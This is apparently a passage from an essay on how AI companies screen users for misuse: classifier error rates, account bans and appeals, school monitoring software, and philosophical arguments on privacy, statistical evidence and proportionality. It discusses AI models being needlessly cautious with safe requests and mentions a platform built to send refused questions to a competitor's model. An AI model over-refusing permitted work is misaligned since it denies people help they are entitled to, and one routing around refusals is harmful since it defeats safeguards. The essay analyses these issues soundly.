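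Human reviewers also rely on the same evidence as the software. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a safety report on a model that can browse the web and carry out tasks, describes a test of how the company enforces its biology rules. Testers working for OpenAI tried to get dangerous information out of the model, and for two days the company sent their conversations through its usual enforcement process. The process queued every active tester for human review, and the reviewers banned them. This is a good result for detection, because the testers were behaving like attackers. But none of them was planning an attack, and reviewers who had only the conversations would have had little chance of noticing that.

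### Accuracy in tests and in use

The same report gives error rates for a real two-stage screen. A fast classifier first flags material about biology. It caught 96.0% of that material, and 73.7% of its flags were correct. A slower reasoning model then looks for content that could help someone make a weapon. It caught 83.8% of the dangerous content in a deliberately difficult set of examples labelled by biologists, and 64.7% of its flags were correct.

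The 64.7% is the share of the model's flags that were correct, so it depends on how many of the test examples were dangerous, which OpenAI doesn't specify. If a tenth were dangerous, the model wrongly flagged about 5% of the safe ones. At that rate, if one exchange in 10,000 were dangerous in real traffic, fewer than 0.2% of its flags would be correct. Everyday conversations are easier to judge than these examples, so the model probably does better in practice, but the published figure isn't enough to tell how much better. OpenAI acknowledges that it tuned the system to catch as much as possible and that the system will therefore sometimes block safe uses.

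A newer system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, has been measured on real traffic. Its first screen reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a second screen that uses more compute. The first screen flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to *From catching bad words to understanding bad intent*, a United Nations University article. The whole system refuses only 0.05%, down from 0.38% for its predecessor, so the second screen clears the vast majority of the early flags. The article calls the 0.05% a false positive rate, but it is a refusal rate, which includes any correct refusals. The two are probably close because nearly all traffic is harmless.

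That rate is per exchange, but a ban applies to a person, who may have sent many messages. If refusals were random, someone who sent 1,000 messages would have a 39% chance of being refused at least once. A moderator that opens someone's history after a single refusal would therefore investigate a large share of its heaviest users.

### Bans and appeals

Anthropic closed 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous half-year (Anthropic, 2026). The rest of this table comes from earlier editions of the same web page, from January 2026, August 2025 and February 2025.

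| Period | Accounts closed | Appeals | Bans reversed | Reversals per 100 appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6 |

The last row is consistent with very different error rates. If every wrongly banned user appealed and won, Anthropic made 42,000 mistakes in six months, or 0.4% of its bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed bans were reversed, it made 1.2 million. Neither figure is a firm limit, because a reviewer can uphold a mistaken ban or reverse a correct one.

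People who appeal are also unlikely to be typical of everyone who is banned. An operator with thousands of fake accounts has little reason to defend each one, and Anthropic found 5,380 fraudulent accounts in a single network, so one operator can add thousands to the total. An innocent user may open an account with another company instead of appealing. The rise from 3.3 to 10.6 reversals per 100 appeals could mean that the bans got worse, the reviews got better, or different people were appealing.

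Most importantly, a correct ban doesn't mean the user was dangerous. Anthropic also closes accounts for breaking its terms of service or for using Claude from a country it doesn't serve. Banning a vaccine researcher in such a country may be correct under the regional rule, but would be a false positive if treated as a judgement that the researcher intended harm. Anthropic doesn't report how many bans followed a search beyond the request, so its figures can't be used to compare request-only with investigative screening.

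Social media companies reverse a larger share of the decisions that users contest than AI companies do. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms in the European Union overturned around 30% of the 165 million decisions that users challenged through the platforms' own complaint systems. *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (European Commission, 2026) also reports almost 50 million reversals. The contested decisions include removing a single post or showing it to fewer people, so the comparison doesn't establish that AI companies ban more accurately. Users may also find a deleted post easier to defend than a private conversation.

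OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) gives no count of bans or reversals, but the company reports on complaints from EU users in spreadsheets published with its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*. The cover letter cautions against comparing services.

An outside reviewer could give a better estimate by checking a random sample of bans, including those that nobody appealed. Existing appeals bodies don't do this. For example, Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) describes an independent body that hears disputes over suspended accounts on six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. That body hears only the disputes that people bring, and none of the six platforms is an AI chatbot.

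### Anthropic's scan of contractor chats

Anthropic once searched a very large set of past conversations and reported what people found when they read the flagged ones (The Next Web, *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, 2026). The search came after Anthropic's filters against biological weapons mistakenly didn't run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced around 133 million exchanges.

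After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 read everything the contractors had typed and flag harmful biology. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had written 757 of them, and most of the others came from red-teaming, in which people attack a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful could have had both peaceful and harmful uses.

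If the 62 flags are treated as a random sample, finding no misuse among them is still compatible with up to about 5% of similar flags being correct, a range that includes the 3.1% in the example. The contractors were also doing paid work for Anthropic, so dangerous people may have been rarer among them than among the public. The scan couldn't measure false negatives, because nobody read the millions of conversations that Claude Sonnet 5 passed.

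The scan also shows how useful information about the sender can be. Knowing who had written the transcripts, and why, explained 95% of the flags. Reading the text more closely could not have explained them as easily, because a good red-teamer's request looks exactly like an attacker's.

But affiliation is a risky reason to stop investigating. Staff read only 30 of the red-teaming transcripts, chosen at random. According to The Next Web, Anthropic concluded in its August 2026 risk report that until April 2026 a would-be attacker could probably have got a job with one of its suppliers, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Such a person's job title would have seemed to explain their requests. Anthropic could reduce this risk by reading all of the several hundred red-teaming transcripts, a small task compared with scanning 133 million exchanges.

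### Schools and child-abuse images

American schools have used software to look for signs of danger in what people type for several years. *Schools are using AI to spy on students* (Lurye, 2025) describes Gaggle, which monitors pupils' school accounts for signs that they may hurt themselves or others. In Lawrence, Kansas, it raised more than 1,200 alerts in ten months. School officials judged almost two-thirds of them to be non-issues, including over 200 set off by homework.

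A little over a third of the alerts concerned something that officials considered real. This is far better than the 0.18% in the example, probably because the software looks for problems such as distress and bullying, which are much more common in schools than planned massacres. If the officials had counted only alerts about planned attacks, the share of correct ones would surely have been much smaller. Officials there credit the software with detecting dozens of imminent threats of suicide or violence, a benefit that the false alarm figure leaves out.

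What happens after an alert doesn't always show whether the alert was right. In Polk County, Florida, nearly 500 Gaggle alerts over four years led to 72 involuntary hospitalizations for mental health. Some of these may have saved a life and others may have wrongly followed a false alert, but the count doesn't show which. Sam Boyd, a lawyer at the Southern Poverty Law Center, told Lurye that a very high number of children remember such an examination as traumatic and damaging.

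Companies have scanned for images of child sexual abuse for longer, and the method they use makes a large difference. Hash-matching finds only images that someone has already identified, so it needs no judgement about the user or their purpose. A classifier has to judge images that nobody has catalogued. Of the 15,079 reports Anthropic sent to the US clearing house in the first half of 2026, hash-matching produced 12,614 and the classifier 2,018. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives a total of 126,597 reports for the same six months. Neither company's figures include how many reports turned out to be mistaken.

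Even specialists who buy these classifiers struggle to find out how accurate they are. Tech Policy Press' *Why AI model cards are an urgent necessity for child safety* explains that an engineer choosing between products typically can't learn how each was built or how often it misses images made by AI. It argues for model cards, documents in which a developer describes what a model does and how well it does it. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* lists one for the company's image classifier. Classifiers that judge users' intentions need model cards too, but it is harder to agree on which of their answers are correct.

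### When is an investigation worth its cost?

Error rates alone can't settle whether to investigate, because the two kinds of mistake don't cost the same. Suppose a moderator has flagged a user and can help, refuse or investigate. Let p be the chance that this user is dangerous, H the harm of helping a dangerous user, D the cost of refusing an innocent one, and I the cost of the intrusion. As before, s and f are the investigation's detection and false-alarm rates. The moderator will refuse anyone whom the investigation confirms as dangerous and help anyone it clears. The expected costs are:

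- helping without a search: pH
- refusing without a search: (1 − p)D
- investigating: p(1 − s)H + (1 − p)fD + I

An investigation may lead the moderator to clear a dangerous user or refuse an innocent one, and it intrudes on both. The moderator should investigate only if the total harm from these errors and the intrusion is less than the harm from either helping or refusing without investigating.

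In the example, p is 0.0018, s is 90% and f is 5%. Suppose H is 10,000, in arbitrary units because only the ratios between the costs matter. Helping without a search then costs 18. If D is 1, refusing costs about 1 and investigating costs 1.85 plus I, the cost of the intrusion, so the moderator should refuse. If D is 20, refusing costs almost 20 and investigating costs 2.8 plus I. Helping, at 18, now costs less than refusing, so the moderator should investigate if I is below about 15.

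The search is worthless at D = 1 because its result wouldn't change what the moderator does. A user whom the search clears still has about a 0.019% chance of being dangerous. With an H of 10,000, the expected harm of helping that user is 1.9, which exceeds the harm of a refusal, so the moderator would refuse either way. The search is also worthless once D passes about 325. A refusal then does so much harm that the moderator should help even users whom the search identifies as dangerous, 97% of whom are innocent.

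A moderator can therefore use the rule even if it can't quantify the harms. Before opening a user's history, it can consider whether anything it might find would change its response. For the newcomer who wants a cover letter, there may be no such finding. Helping a banned user write a cover letter does almost no harm, so the shared payment card gives no reason to investigate until the newcomer asks for something riskier. A company might still want to enforce the earlier ban, but that is a separate purpose from preventing harm from this request.

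The rule is much less favourable to searching everyone. For a user picked at random, p is 0.00001, and the expected loss from helping is 0.1. If D is 20, the expected loss from a search's false alarms is about 1, ten times as much, even if the search itself were free and bothered nobody. Shared evidence also weakens the case for searching flagged users. If the investigation wrongly confirms 38.5% of innocent flagged users instead of 5%, the highest intrusion worth accepting falls from about 15 to 8.5.

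### What a refusal costs

The harm from a wrongful refusal, D, depends on what the user was trying to do. Someone refused help with a cover letter loses a few minutes. The virologist may lose a grant, and people who would have received her vaccine may be harmed more. OpenAI deliberately accepts some of this harm in the rules for its browsing model. It trained the model never to give detailed, actionable help with high-risk biology, a category that includes work on vaccines and medicines. Testers with doctorates relevant to biosafety also reported 25 cases in which OpenAI's model was needlessly cautious in a safe conversation.

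The harm a refusal does also depends on how the model refuses. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave 480 people requests to a chatbot, each with an invented motive that was either harmless or malicious. The participants rated 3,840 exchanges, with responses ranging from flat refusal to full help. Partial answers, which gave general information but no actionable details, cut negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals. The user's motive barely affected the ratings.

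These reactions came from people playing a part, and the requests were everyday ones, such as one for classic jokes, so they measure annoyance better than the harm of losing a grant. Zheng and colleagues also designed the partial answers to be vague without indicating this, so a scientist might mistake one for the model's best answer. A company could avoid this by having the model state that it has left something out, though users might then like the answer less.

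Still, a partial answer adds a fourth option to the rule and can make an investigation unnecessary. Suppose it removes 90% of the harm of helping a dangerous user and half of the harm of refusing an innocent one. These figures, like those in the example, are invented. With H at 10,000 and D at 20, the partial answer has an expected harm of about 12, less than either helping in full or refusing outright. An investigation would then be worthwhile only if the harm of the intrusion were below 9, instead of 15.

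### What a missed danger costs

H is harder to estimate than D. According to Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, which the blogger thezvi (2026) quotes in *Anthropic Risk Report*, even a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars or more in expected damage. Annoying a few thousand biologists seems a small harm by comparison.

But H is the damage from a pandemic multiplied by the chance that this particular help leads to one, and estimates of that chance vary widely. For a catastrophe caused by a well-resourced group with a new kind of weapon, Anthropic's estimates ran from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. thezvi thinks even the high end is too low, and distrusts arguments that reach a small number by multiplying the probabilities of several unlikely steps.

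The high estimate is 400 times the low one, which is enough uncertainty to reverse the decision. With D at 20, a moderator that sets H at 10,000 should investigate, as long as the intrusion is modest. If H is 400 times lower, it should help the flagged user without investigating. If H is 400 times higher, it should refuse without investigating, because even a 10% chance of wrongly clearing a dangerous user would risk too much harm. Investigation is the best choice only between these extremes, where the danger is serious but a refusal would also do real damage.

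H also depends on what the user could do without the moderator's help. The platform that Anthropic shut out after the chikungunya request was built to send refused questions to a competitor's model. If the competitor answers, a refusal by Anthropic prevents little harm, even when it follows an investigation. The investigation could still be worthwhile if it leads to a warning that other companies act on.

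### Who bears the errors?

In the example, the request screen wrongly flags one innocent user in 200, but real false positives wouldn't be spread so evenly. Suppose that 10,000 of the million users are biologists and that they receive 4,000 of the 5,000 false flags. Then the screen wrongly flags 40% of the biologists and 0.1% of everyone else. Most users would never be flagged and might reasonably think the screen works well, while many biologists would find the service hard to use.

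People whose work gets them flagged by mistake are likely to be flagged repeatedly, since their work doesn't change. Their record will look worse each time unless the moderator removes the flags it has found to be mistaken. Security researchers have this problem. So do people who reach a service through a reseller or a shared network, where an error in linking accounts can add a stranger's record to their own.

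How much an error hurts depends partly on whether the person can prove it. In Lawrence, Gaggle flagged a photography class's work for nudity, and the pictures disappeared from the students' online storage. Some students could show that the alarm was false only because they had copies on their own devices. If an AI company closes a user's account, the user may similarly lose access to the conversations that would show what a request was for. Children have even less power to contest a mistake, and the consequences can be severe. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whom police arrested over a joke that Gaggle had flagged.

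False negatives mostly harm people who never used the service. The second invented user, for example, threatened a former manager who has no account, can't appeal, and doesn't know that a moderator is weighing the threat. A policy that counted only users' complaints would not count any harm to the manager.

The company that chooses the policy bears only part of these costs. A wrongly refused customer costs it a subscription at most, and a search that the user never learns about costs it almost nothing. If I is really 20 and D is 20, the moderator should help without searching under the rule, but a company that counts I as zero will search. The company may also give too little weight to H, because the victims of an attack are mostly strangers and a strict screen drives paying customers to its rivals. After a well-known failure, though, it has more reason to search too much than too little,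 because a missed attacker can bring lawsuits and headlines, while a thousand wrongly refused biologists usually bring neither.

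## Can a search wrong someone even when it does them no harm?

Suppose a moderator reads a year of the virologist's conversations, finds nothing worrying and helps her with the grant application. It keeps no notes, and she never learns about the search. The rule for deciding when to investigate includes a term, I, for how bad the intrusion is. If only harm counts, I seems to be zero here, and a moderator could read anything as long as it was discreet. Most people would still object to being searched this way. Whether they would be right depends on what privacy protects, and philosophers disagree about that.

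### Control and the right audience

The American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson thought a harmless search could be wrong, but for reasons that have little to do with privacy itself. In *The Right to Privacy* (1975), she argued that the right to privacy is a loose bundle of other rights, mainly over one's property and one's own body. If a neighbour points an X-ray device at your safe to see a picture you keep there, he uses your property without permission. That wrongs you even if he does nothing with what he sees. Thomson thought the wrong lay in how he got the information, because nobody violates a person's right to privacy merely by knowing something.

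Thomson's view gives an AI company's users little protection. According to *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (Rumbold and Wilson, 2018), she held that someone who leaves a picture where visitors can hardly avoid seeing it has waived the right to keep it private, even if she left it there by accident. The virologist typed her questions into the company's own service, and her posts are public. Thomson's view would rule out hacking into her email, but apparently not reading her whole account history and everything she has posted.

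Marmor (2014), in *What Is the Right to Privacy?*, bases the right on people's interest in having reasonable control over how they present themselves to others. That control requires being able to predict where information about them will go. Someone violates the right by changing these conditions so that people lose some of their control without good reason. The virologist chose what to tell each audience without knowing that a moderator would put it all together, so a secret search of her posts could violate her right even if it did her no harm. On this view, a search is less objectionable if the company has announced it, since users can then decide what to type.

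Nobody can have complete control, and Marmor accepts that the public sometimes has a legitimate interest in what a person would rather hide. His example, quoted in Munch's *Don't Look* (2021), is money held offshore, which tax officials are entitled to know about even if the owner objects. An AI company might claim a similar interest in knowing who wants help with a virus. But the law defines what a tax authority may ask for, whereas the company would largely decide for itself how much the public needs it to know.

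Helen Nissenbaum, a professor of information science, explains how collecting public facts can be wrong. Her theory of contextual integrity replaces the distinction between private and public information with norms about how information should flow. As Rumbold and Wilson summarize it, whether a flow is appropriate depends on the type of information, the roles of its subject, sender and recipient, and the terms under which the sender passes it on. For example, a doctor who learns of a patient's illness in confidence breaks these norms by telling the patient's employer.

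Suppose the virologist once wrote about her depression, under her own name, on a public forum for patients, where she hoped to reach people who might offer support. If a moderator uses the post to judge whether she is dangerous, the information goes to a very different recipient for a very different purpose, even though it was already public. Her staff page exists to tell strangers where she works, so checking it doesn't take the information out of its intended context. Reading the post and checking the staff page are both level 5 searches, but checking the page is probably less intrusive than reading an old conversation about her marriage, which is only level 3. The levels measure how far a moderator looks, which is an imperfect guide to how much it intrudes.

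This theory is hard to apply to AI services because they are too new to have settled norms. If every company read its users' histories, people would come to expect it, and that expectation might seem to justify the practice. Nissenbaum responds by considering whether a new flow of information serves the purposes and values of the setting. People use chatbots to think through half-formed ideas and to ask questions they would be embarrassed to ask a colleague. Routine searches would make chatbots less useful for this, even if users had grown used to the searches.

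### Is it wrong to draw a conclusion?

In 2014 Samaritans, a charity that runs a suicide-prevention helpline in the UK and Ireland, launched an app called Radar. People who signed up received an alert when someone they followed on Twitter seemed to be in distress. Samaritans did not tell the people who wrote the tweets or ask for their consent, and it said that privacy was not an issue because the tweets were public. Many people were angry, and the charity withdrew the app after nine days.

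Like a moderator that searches the web, Radar was a well-meant safety tool that inferred people's states of mind from public text. Rumbold and Wilson argue that Samaritans misunderstood what people do when they post, because a person can waive a right only on purpose. Someone who posts a tweet means to publish its words but may not know what else a reader could infer from them, so in their view she keeps her right to privacy over those further facts.

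Rumbold and Wilson give the example of Annabel, an actress who publishes her DNA to support medical research, unaware that experts can tell from it that she has a rare genetic disorder. A researcher who works this out and tells the newspapers violates her right to privacy. More surprisingly, Rumbold and Wilson accept that Sherlock Holmes would infringe that right just by trying to deduce the disorder from the stories she tells at a party, if he knew she wanted to keep it secret.

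Their view still permits some inferences. People often can't help drawing a conclusion, and then they do nothing wrong. The duty also covers only facts that someone has reason to think a person wants to keep private. And infringing a right can be justified, as when a detective looks into a suspect's private life. So a moderator would need a good reason to infer the virologist's intentions, but stopping a biological attack could be one.

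Rumbold and Wilson also exclude judgements of character from the right to privacy, because whether someone is honest or wise is for other people to decide. It is unclear whether this exclusion covers a moderator's conclusions. "This user is dangerous" sounds like a judgement of character, but "This user plans to poison someone" is about a plan the user is keeping secret, so the right to privacy would seem to cover it. Even so, preventing a murder would easily justify infringing that right.

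Mainz (2022), in *Inferences and the Right to Privacy*, replies that someone who has obtained information legitimately may infer anything from it. Smith tells his friend Tom, a doctor, that he is on dialysis, without realizing that this means his kidneys have failed. Tom infers that they have. He has taken nothing from Smith, and because each step was innocent, Mainz can't see how Tom could have wronged him. Mainz applies the same reasoning to a man who uses a machine-learning model to predict his neighbour's vote from the neighbour's pickup truck. If that were wrong, Mainz argues, a man who knew he would infer his neighbour's vote from the truck might have to cover his ears whenever the neighbour talked about it.

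Munch, by contrast, compares X-raying a safe to learn its contents with predicting them from statistics about the owner, and finds no principled reason to object only to the X-ray. One objection to the X-ray is that the person who looks might misuse what he learns, but he could misuse a confident prediction in the same way. The prediction gives him only a probability, but a person can suffer because others are 90% sure of her secret. Munch calls this kind of privacy "credal privacy", from credence, the philosophical term for a degree of confidence.

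Mainz's argument is strongest for levels 1 and 2, because a model can't decide how to answer a question without understanding it, and understanding it involves inference. But the argument applies only to information that the moderator obtained legitimately. Mainz doesn't try to settle whether the moderator may open an old conversation or look up a user's name. Mainz also accepts that collecting harmless-looking facts can be deceptive if the speaker doesn't foresee the conclusion the facts will support. A chatbot that asked the virologist friendly questions about her colleagues in order to assess her could be deceptive in this way.

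The comparison with a talkative neighbour also suits people better than companies. A person can't help noticing a truck, but a company largely chooses what its software infers. Munch's comparison is therefore more persuasive when a company builds a system to predict something that users have chosen not to disclose.

### Does it matter if no human reads the results?

Software does most of the reading in moderation, and employees never see most of what it reads. On one common view, a person loses privacy only when someone learns a fact about her. The philosopher Kevin Macnish applied this view to the US National Security Agency, which had collected huge amounts of phone and internet data but never looked at most of it. He concluded that the agency had mostly not violated people's privacy rights, though it may have wronged them in another way. By the same reasoning, software that scans a million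 conversations and flags none of them would not intrude on anyone's privacy.

Munch argues in *Why the NSA didn't diminish your privacy* that someone can violate the right to privacy without learning anything. The right protects people against certain kinds of inquiry, and a person inquires when she wants to answer a question and takes steps towards the answer. A man who hides a camera in someone's house has begun an inquiry even if he never watches the footage. A woman who reads another's diary has also inquired, even if she reasons so badly that all her conclusions are false. But someone who buys an X-ray device to spy on a neighbour and never uses it has only acquired the means to inquire.

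On this account, a company inquires into the virologist if it runs software over her conversations to find out what she intends, whether or not an employee reads the result, but not if it only stores them so that she can reopen them. The diary example also applies to mistaken searches. A moderator that confuses the virologist with a stranger may violate the rights of both, even if it learns nothing true about either.

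Munch doesn't claim that every inquiry violates someone's right. If every inquiry did, even request-only screening would violate a right, because a company that runs a classifier on a request is also trying to answer a question. Munch's account shows that the lack of a human reader isn't enough to establish that an inquiry wrongs no one, but we need other arguments to determine which inquiries are wrong.

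A moderator can also intrude by accident. Marmor imagined a man who plays carelessly with a new X-ray machine and aims it at a neighbour's wall. Munch treats this as the negligent version of the same wrong, much as the law distinguishes careless killing from murder. Ko and colleagues tested models that linked anonymous records to named people during a harmless task. A company that knows its models can do this would also be negligent if it took no precautions.

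Still, it is better if no human reads the results, because a human might gossip about a user's marriage or recognize her at a conference. A scan would be close to harmless if nobody read it, it left no record and it changed nothing. But a moderator scans conversations to decide how to treat people, and it can refuse or delay an answer without involving an employee.

### Have users agreed to it?

An AI company can reply to many of these objections that users accepted its terms. On Rumbold and Wilson's view, this reply is weak, because someone who clicks "agree" without reading has not intentionally given up anything in particular. Mainz, following Munch, describes a more accommodating view on which consent is an act of communication, so anyone who behaves in a way that communicates agreement has agreed, whatever they were thinking. Ordinary business would be difficult without some rule like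 this.

But even on that view, users agree only to what the terms describe. OpenAI's privacy policies, for example, don't say that the company looks up individual users, so accepting them is poor evidence of consent to such a search. Users also can't easily refuse terms if every good model comes with similar ones.

People also don't know what their words reveal. *Beyond PII* (Wang, Taft and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 240 people in the United States. Each read four short texts and estimated whether a language model could infer eight attributes from them, such as the writer's age, income or occupation. The researchers then told participants which attribute a model could infer, asked how concerned they would be about including the text in a chat, and invited them to rewrite it to prevent the inference.

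The participants' estimates were only a little better than chance, and nearly half expressed concern once they knew the answer. Their rewrites worked in 28% of cases, and the strategy they used most often, paraphrasing, was the least effective. ChatGPT did better at the same task. The texts were artificial online comments, so people may judge their own writing more accurately. But if they can't anticipate that a model will guess their age, they probably can't anticipate what it could infer about their intentions from a year of conversations.

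For *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) built a tool that drew inferences from the ChatGPT histories of 18 regular users, who then rated 215 of those inferences. The average comfort rating was 4.0 out of 5, and most participants were more curious than upset. However, 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

People were much less comfortable with intrusive inferences that surprised them. The 23 surprising ones had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for the 12 that were expected. This fits Marmor's claim that people need to be able to predict where information about them will go. It also suggests that a company can make a search less disturbing by explaining it beforehand, although people can get used to treatment that still wrongs them.

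Participants rated 166 inferences as accurate, but thought 23 of these were not useful for the system to know. Another 22 inferences were both inaccurate and uncomfortable. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request. A moderator that made the same kind of mistake could read a novelist's murder scene as a real plan.

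The ratings also depended on who would use the inference. On average, participants rated its use by the AI platform to improve conversations at 3.75, by advertisers at 2.58, and by outside tools that act on a user's behalf at 2.34. This supports contextual integrity, since the same inference was more acceptable in some uses than in others. But each recipient had a different purpose, so the ratings don't show whether the recipient or the purpose mattered more.

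One participant was comfortable with the platform's use of inferences because "I've basically, like, consented and signed away that violation." Others might say the same about safety screening, but Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about it. Someone may be willing to let ChatGPT use an inference to write better emails but not to let OpenAI use it when deciding whether to call the police. The 18 participants were also unusually familiar with AI, and people who dislike being profiled may have been less likely to volunteer.

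Finally, a user can't consent for other people. If the newcomer is the banned user's sister, she may be banned because of terms her brother accepted. A search of someone's social media also turns up friends and relatives who may never have used the service. Zeide (2024), in *Privacy Loss and Harm in an Era of Inference*, endorses legal scholar Ignacio Cofone's criticism that privacy law relies too much on individual control and following procedures. A company could obtain every user's agreement in the approved way and still wrong these friends and relatives.

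### Being treated as a suspect

In a criminal trial, the presumption of innocence means that the prosecution has to prove its case. Many people also accept a broader moral principle that everyone deserves the benefit of the doubt until they give some reason for suspicion. Critics of mass surveillance often argue that it violates this principle by treating the whole population as suspects.

The philosopher Katerina Hadjimatheou disputes this in *The Relative Moral Risks of Untargeted and Targeted Surveillance* (2014). She argues that in many cases, surveillance of everyone treats people less like suspects than surveillance of a chosen few. Airport security makes this plausible, since few passengers feel accused when everyone walks through the scanner, but a passenger the guards take aside may well feel accused. Hadjimatheou thinks untargeted surveillance is easiest to justify when it enforces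 the rules of a particular activity or institution, and that targeted surveillance generally suits law enforcement better.

Software that scans every request to an AI model is much like an airport scanner, which checks everyone. A moderator that opens one person's history singles that person out, so it owes them a reason that it doesn't owe everyone else. Fairness doesn't require it to open everyone's history, though. A scanner checks a bag for a few seconds, whereas a year of conversations may reveal a person's illnesses, debts and quarrels.

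Nobody sees a moderator open a user's history, so the search itself doesn't damage the user's reputation, as being taken aside by guards in front of other passengers might. But because the virologist doesn't know she is being investigated, she can't explain her research the way a passenger can explain what is in the bag.

In a later paper, from 2017, Hadjimatheou treats the presumption of innocence as a protection against wrongly making someone a criminal, and argues that surveillance can sometimes strengthen that protection by clearing innocent people. The earlier example of a million users partly supports her, since the investigation cleared most of the innocent people the request screen had flagged. But they needed clearing only because the company's own screen had flagged them by mistake, so the company has reason to improve the screen as well as to investigate.

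### Evidence about a person and evidence about a group

Even a very high probability that someone did wrong may not justify acting against them. A well-known example is the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen's gatecrasher paradox, which Schauer (2021) says in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification* has long dominated the debate. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organizers sue one spectator, with no evidence except these numbers. There is a 50.1% chance that he didn't pay, and civil courts normally require only that a claim be more likely true than not. Yet it seems unfair to make him pay, and it would still seem unfair if 900 people had sneaked in.

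Thomson's explanation in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) was that a court needs evidence with a suitable causal connection to what the defendant did. If a witness saw the man climb the fence, his climbing caused the testimony. The number of unpaid seats has no such connection to him in particular.

In *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012), David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed a different test, which is whether the evidence would have been different if the defendant were innocent. If he had paid, a good witness would probably not have accused him, but the attendance figures would have been almost the same. They argued that this matters because of incentives, since buying a ticket would give a spectator little protection if a court would hold spectators liable on the figures alone.

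*Bare Statistical Evidence and the Right to Security* gives a third reason. A state that puts people at risk of wrongful punishment has to show concern for avoiding it, and so it can't ignore the possibility of innocence that statistics leave open. This argument is about courts, but a company that can ban people or report them to the police also puts the innocent at risk.

The newcomer's payment card fails the test that Enoch, Spectre and Fisher proposed, because the card would be the same if she were the banned user's innocent sister. Banning her because most people with such cards turn out to be banned users would also give her no reason to follow the rules. The man who typed that he would kill his manager has provided better evidence, because it is about him. But he might have typed the same words for a thriller, so they are stronger evidence of what he wrote than of what he plans. Schauer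 also asks what statistical evidence is supposed to be evidence of. In the newcomer's case, the company would have to decide whether it is trying to prove that she is linked to a banned user, that she is trying to evade a ban, or that she intends to cause harm.

This argument can support a search. If the moderator knows only that the virologist works at a military institute, it can judge her only by what people at such institutes usually do. Reading her earlier questions would give it evidence about her own conduct. Fairness is therefore a reason to look before accusing her, even though looking intrudes on her privacy. The moderator can often avoid this conflict by declining to give dangerous details without judging her, much as a pharmacist who asks everyone for a prescription accuses no one of being an addict.

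Ruling out statistical evidence altogether would be too strict. Spam filters use it constantly, and an eyewitness can be less reliable than a good statistic. Statistics may be enough to justify a short delay or a question about the purpose of a request, since neither burdens an innocent person much. But a company should have evidence of what someone has done before banning them or reporting them to the police.

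### Who has lost the right to object?

A would-be poisoner has less reason to complain about a search than the virologist does. Philosophers who write about self-defence and war explain this through liability. People responsible for a threat of wrongful harm lose some of their protection against the means needed to stop it. One of these philosophers, Jeff McMahan, distinguishes narrow proportionality, which limits harm to liable people, from wide proportionality, which limits harm to bystanders.

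The distinction changes how much weight a moderator should give to intrusions. In the example of a million users, it investigates 5,009 people, of whom nine are dangerous. It might discount the intrusion on those nine, but the other 5,000 have done nothing to lose their rights. Since the moderator can't tell them apart beforehand, it has to give the intrusion almost full weight for everyone it investigates, and it can't justify a search on the grounds that a poisoner deserves little privacy.

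Some innocent people may be partly responsible for the suspicion they attract. If the second user was joking about killing his manager, he could easily have avoided causing alarm, so it seems fair for him to put up with a brief check. The virologist did nothing comparable by asking a normal question for her job, nor did the newcomer by using a family member's card.

Liability also has limits. Rumbold and Wilson suggest that catching a murderer might justify a detective in learning certain details about a suspect and sharing them with certain colleagues, but not in learning everything or telling everyone. Similarly, a would-be poisoner's plans may justify reading his questions about toxins, but not conversations about his divorce that have nothing to do with the threat.

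Macnish took a fuller set of conditions from the just war tradition in *Just Surveillance?* (2014). Before starting surveillance, one should consider:

- the reason for it
- whether the person or body ordering it has the authority to do so
- whether they have declared their intention
- whether it is a last resort
- how likely it is to succeed
- whether it is proportionate

Once an investigation has begun, its methods should be proportionate, and investigators should avoid watching people who are not appropriate targets.

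The last-resort condition is especially useful for an AI moderator, which could ask the virologist what the research is for, or offer her a partial answer, before it opens her history. The chance of success matters for level 5 because the government's experience with social media checks suggests that browsing someone's posts rarely reveals a threat. The declaration condition counts against searches that the company's terms don't mention, but the company can describe a type of search in advance without warning each person it investigates.

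The condition about authority is harder to meet. A company can reasonably enforce rules on its own service, but it has a weaker claim to examine a customer's life elsewhere. The comparison with war is also imperfect, because the virologist is a paying customer, not the citizen of an enemy state, and the company can usually protect the public by refusing to help her. Macnish's list also doesn't specify how much weight each condition should have. Courts ask similar questions when they apply the legal test of proportionality, but the judge who answers them didn't order the search, whereas a company that applies the conditions to its own searches would be judging its own case.

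## What does the legal test of proportionality ask?

Courts in Canada, the UK, Germany and the European Union use the proportionality test to decide whether a government may limit a right. A limit is lawful only if it has a legitimate aim, it helps to achieve that aim, no milder measure would achieve it as well, and its benefit justifies the harm to the right.

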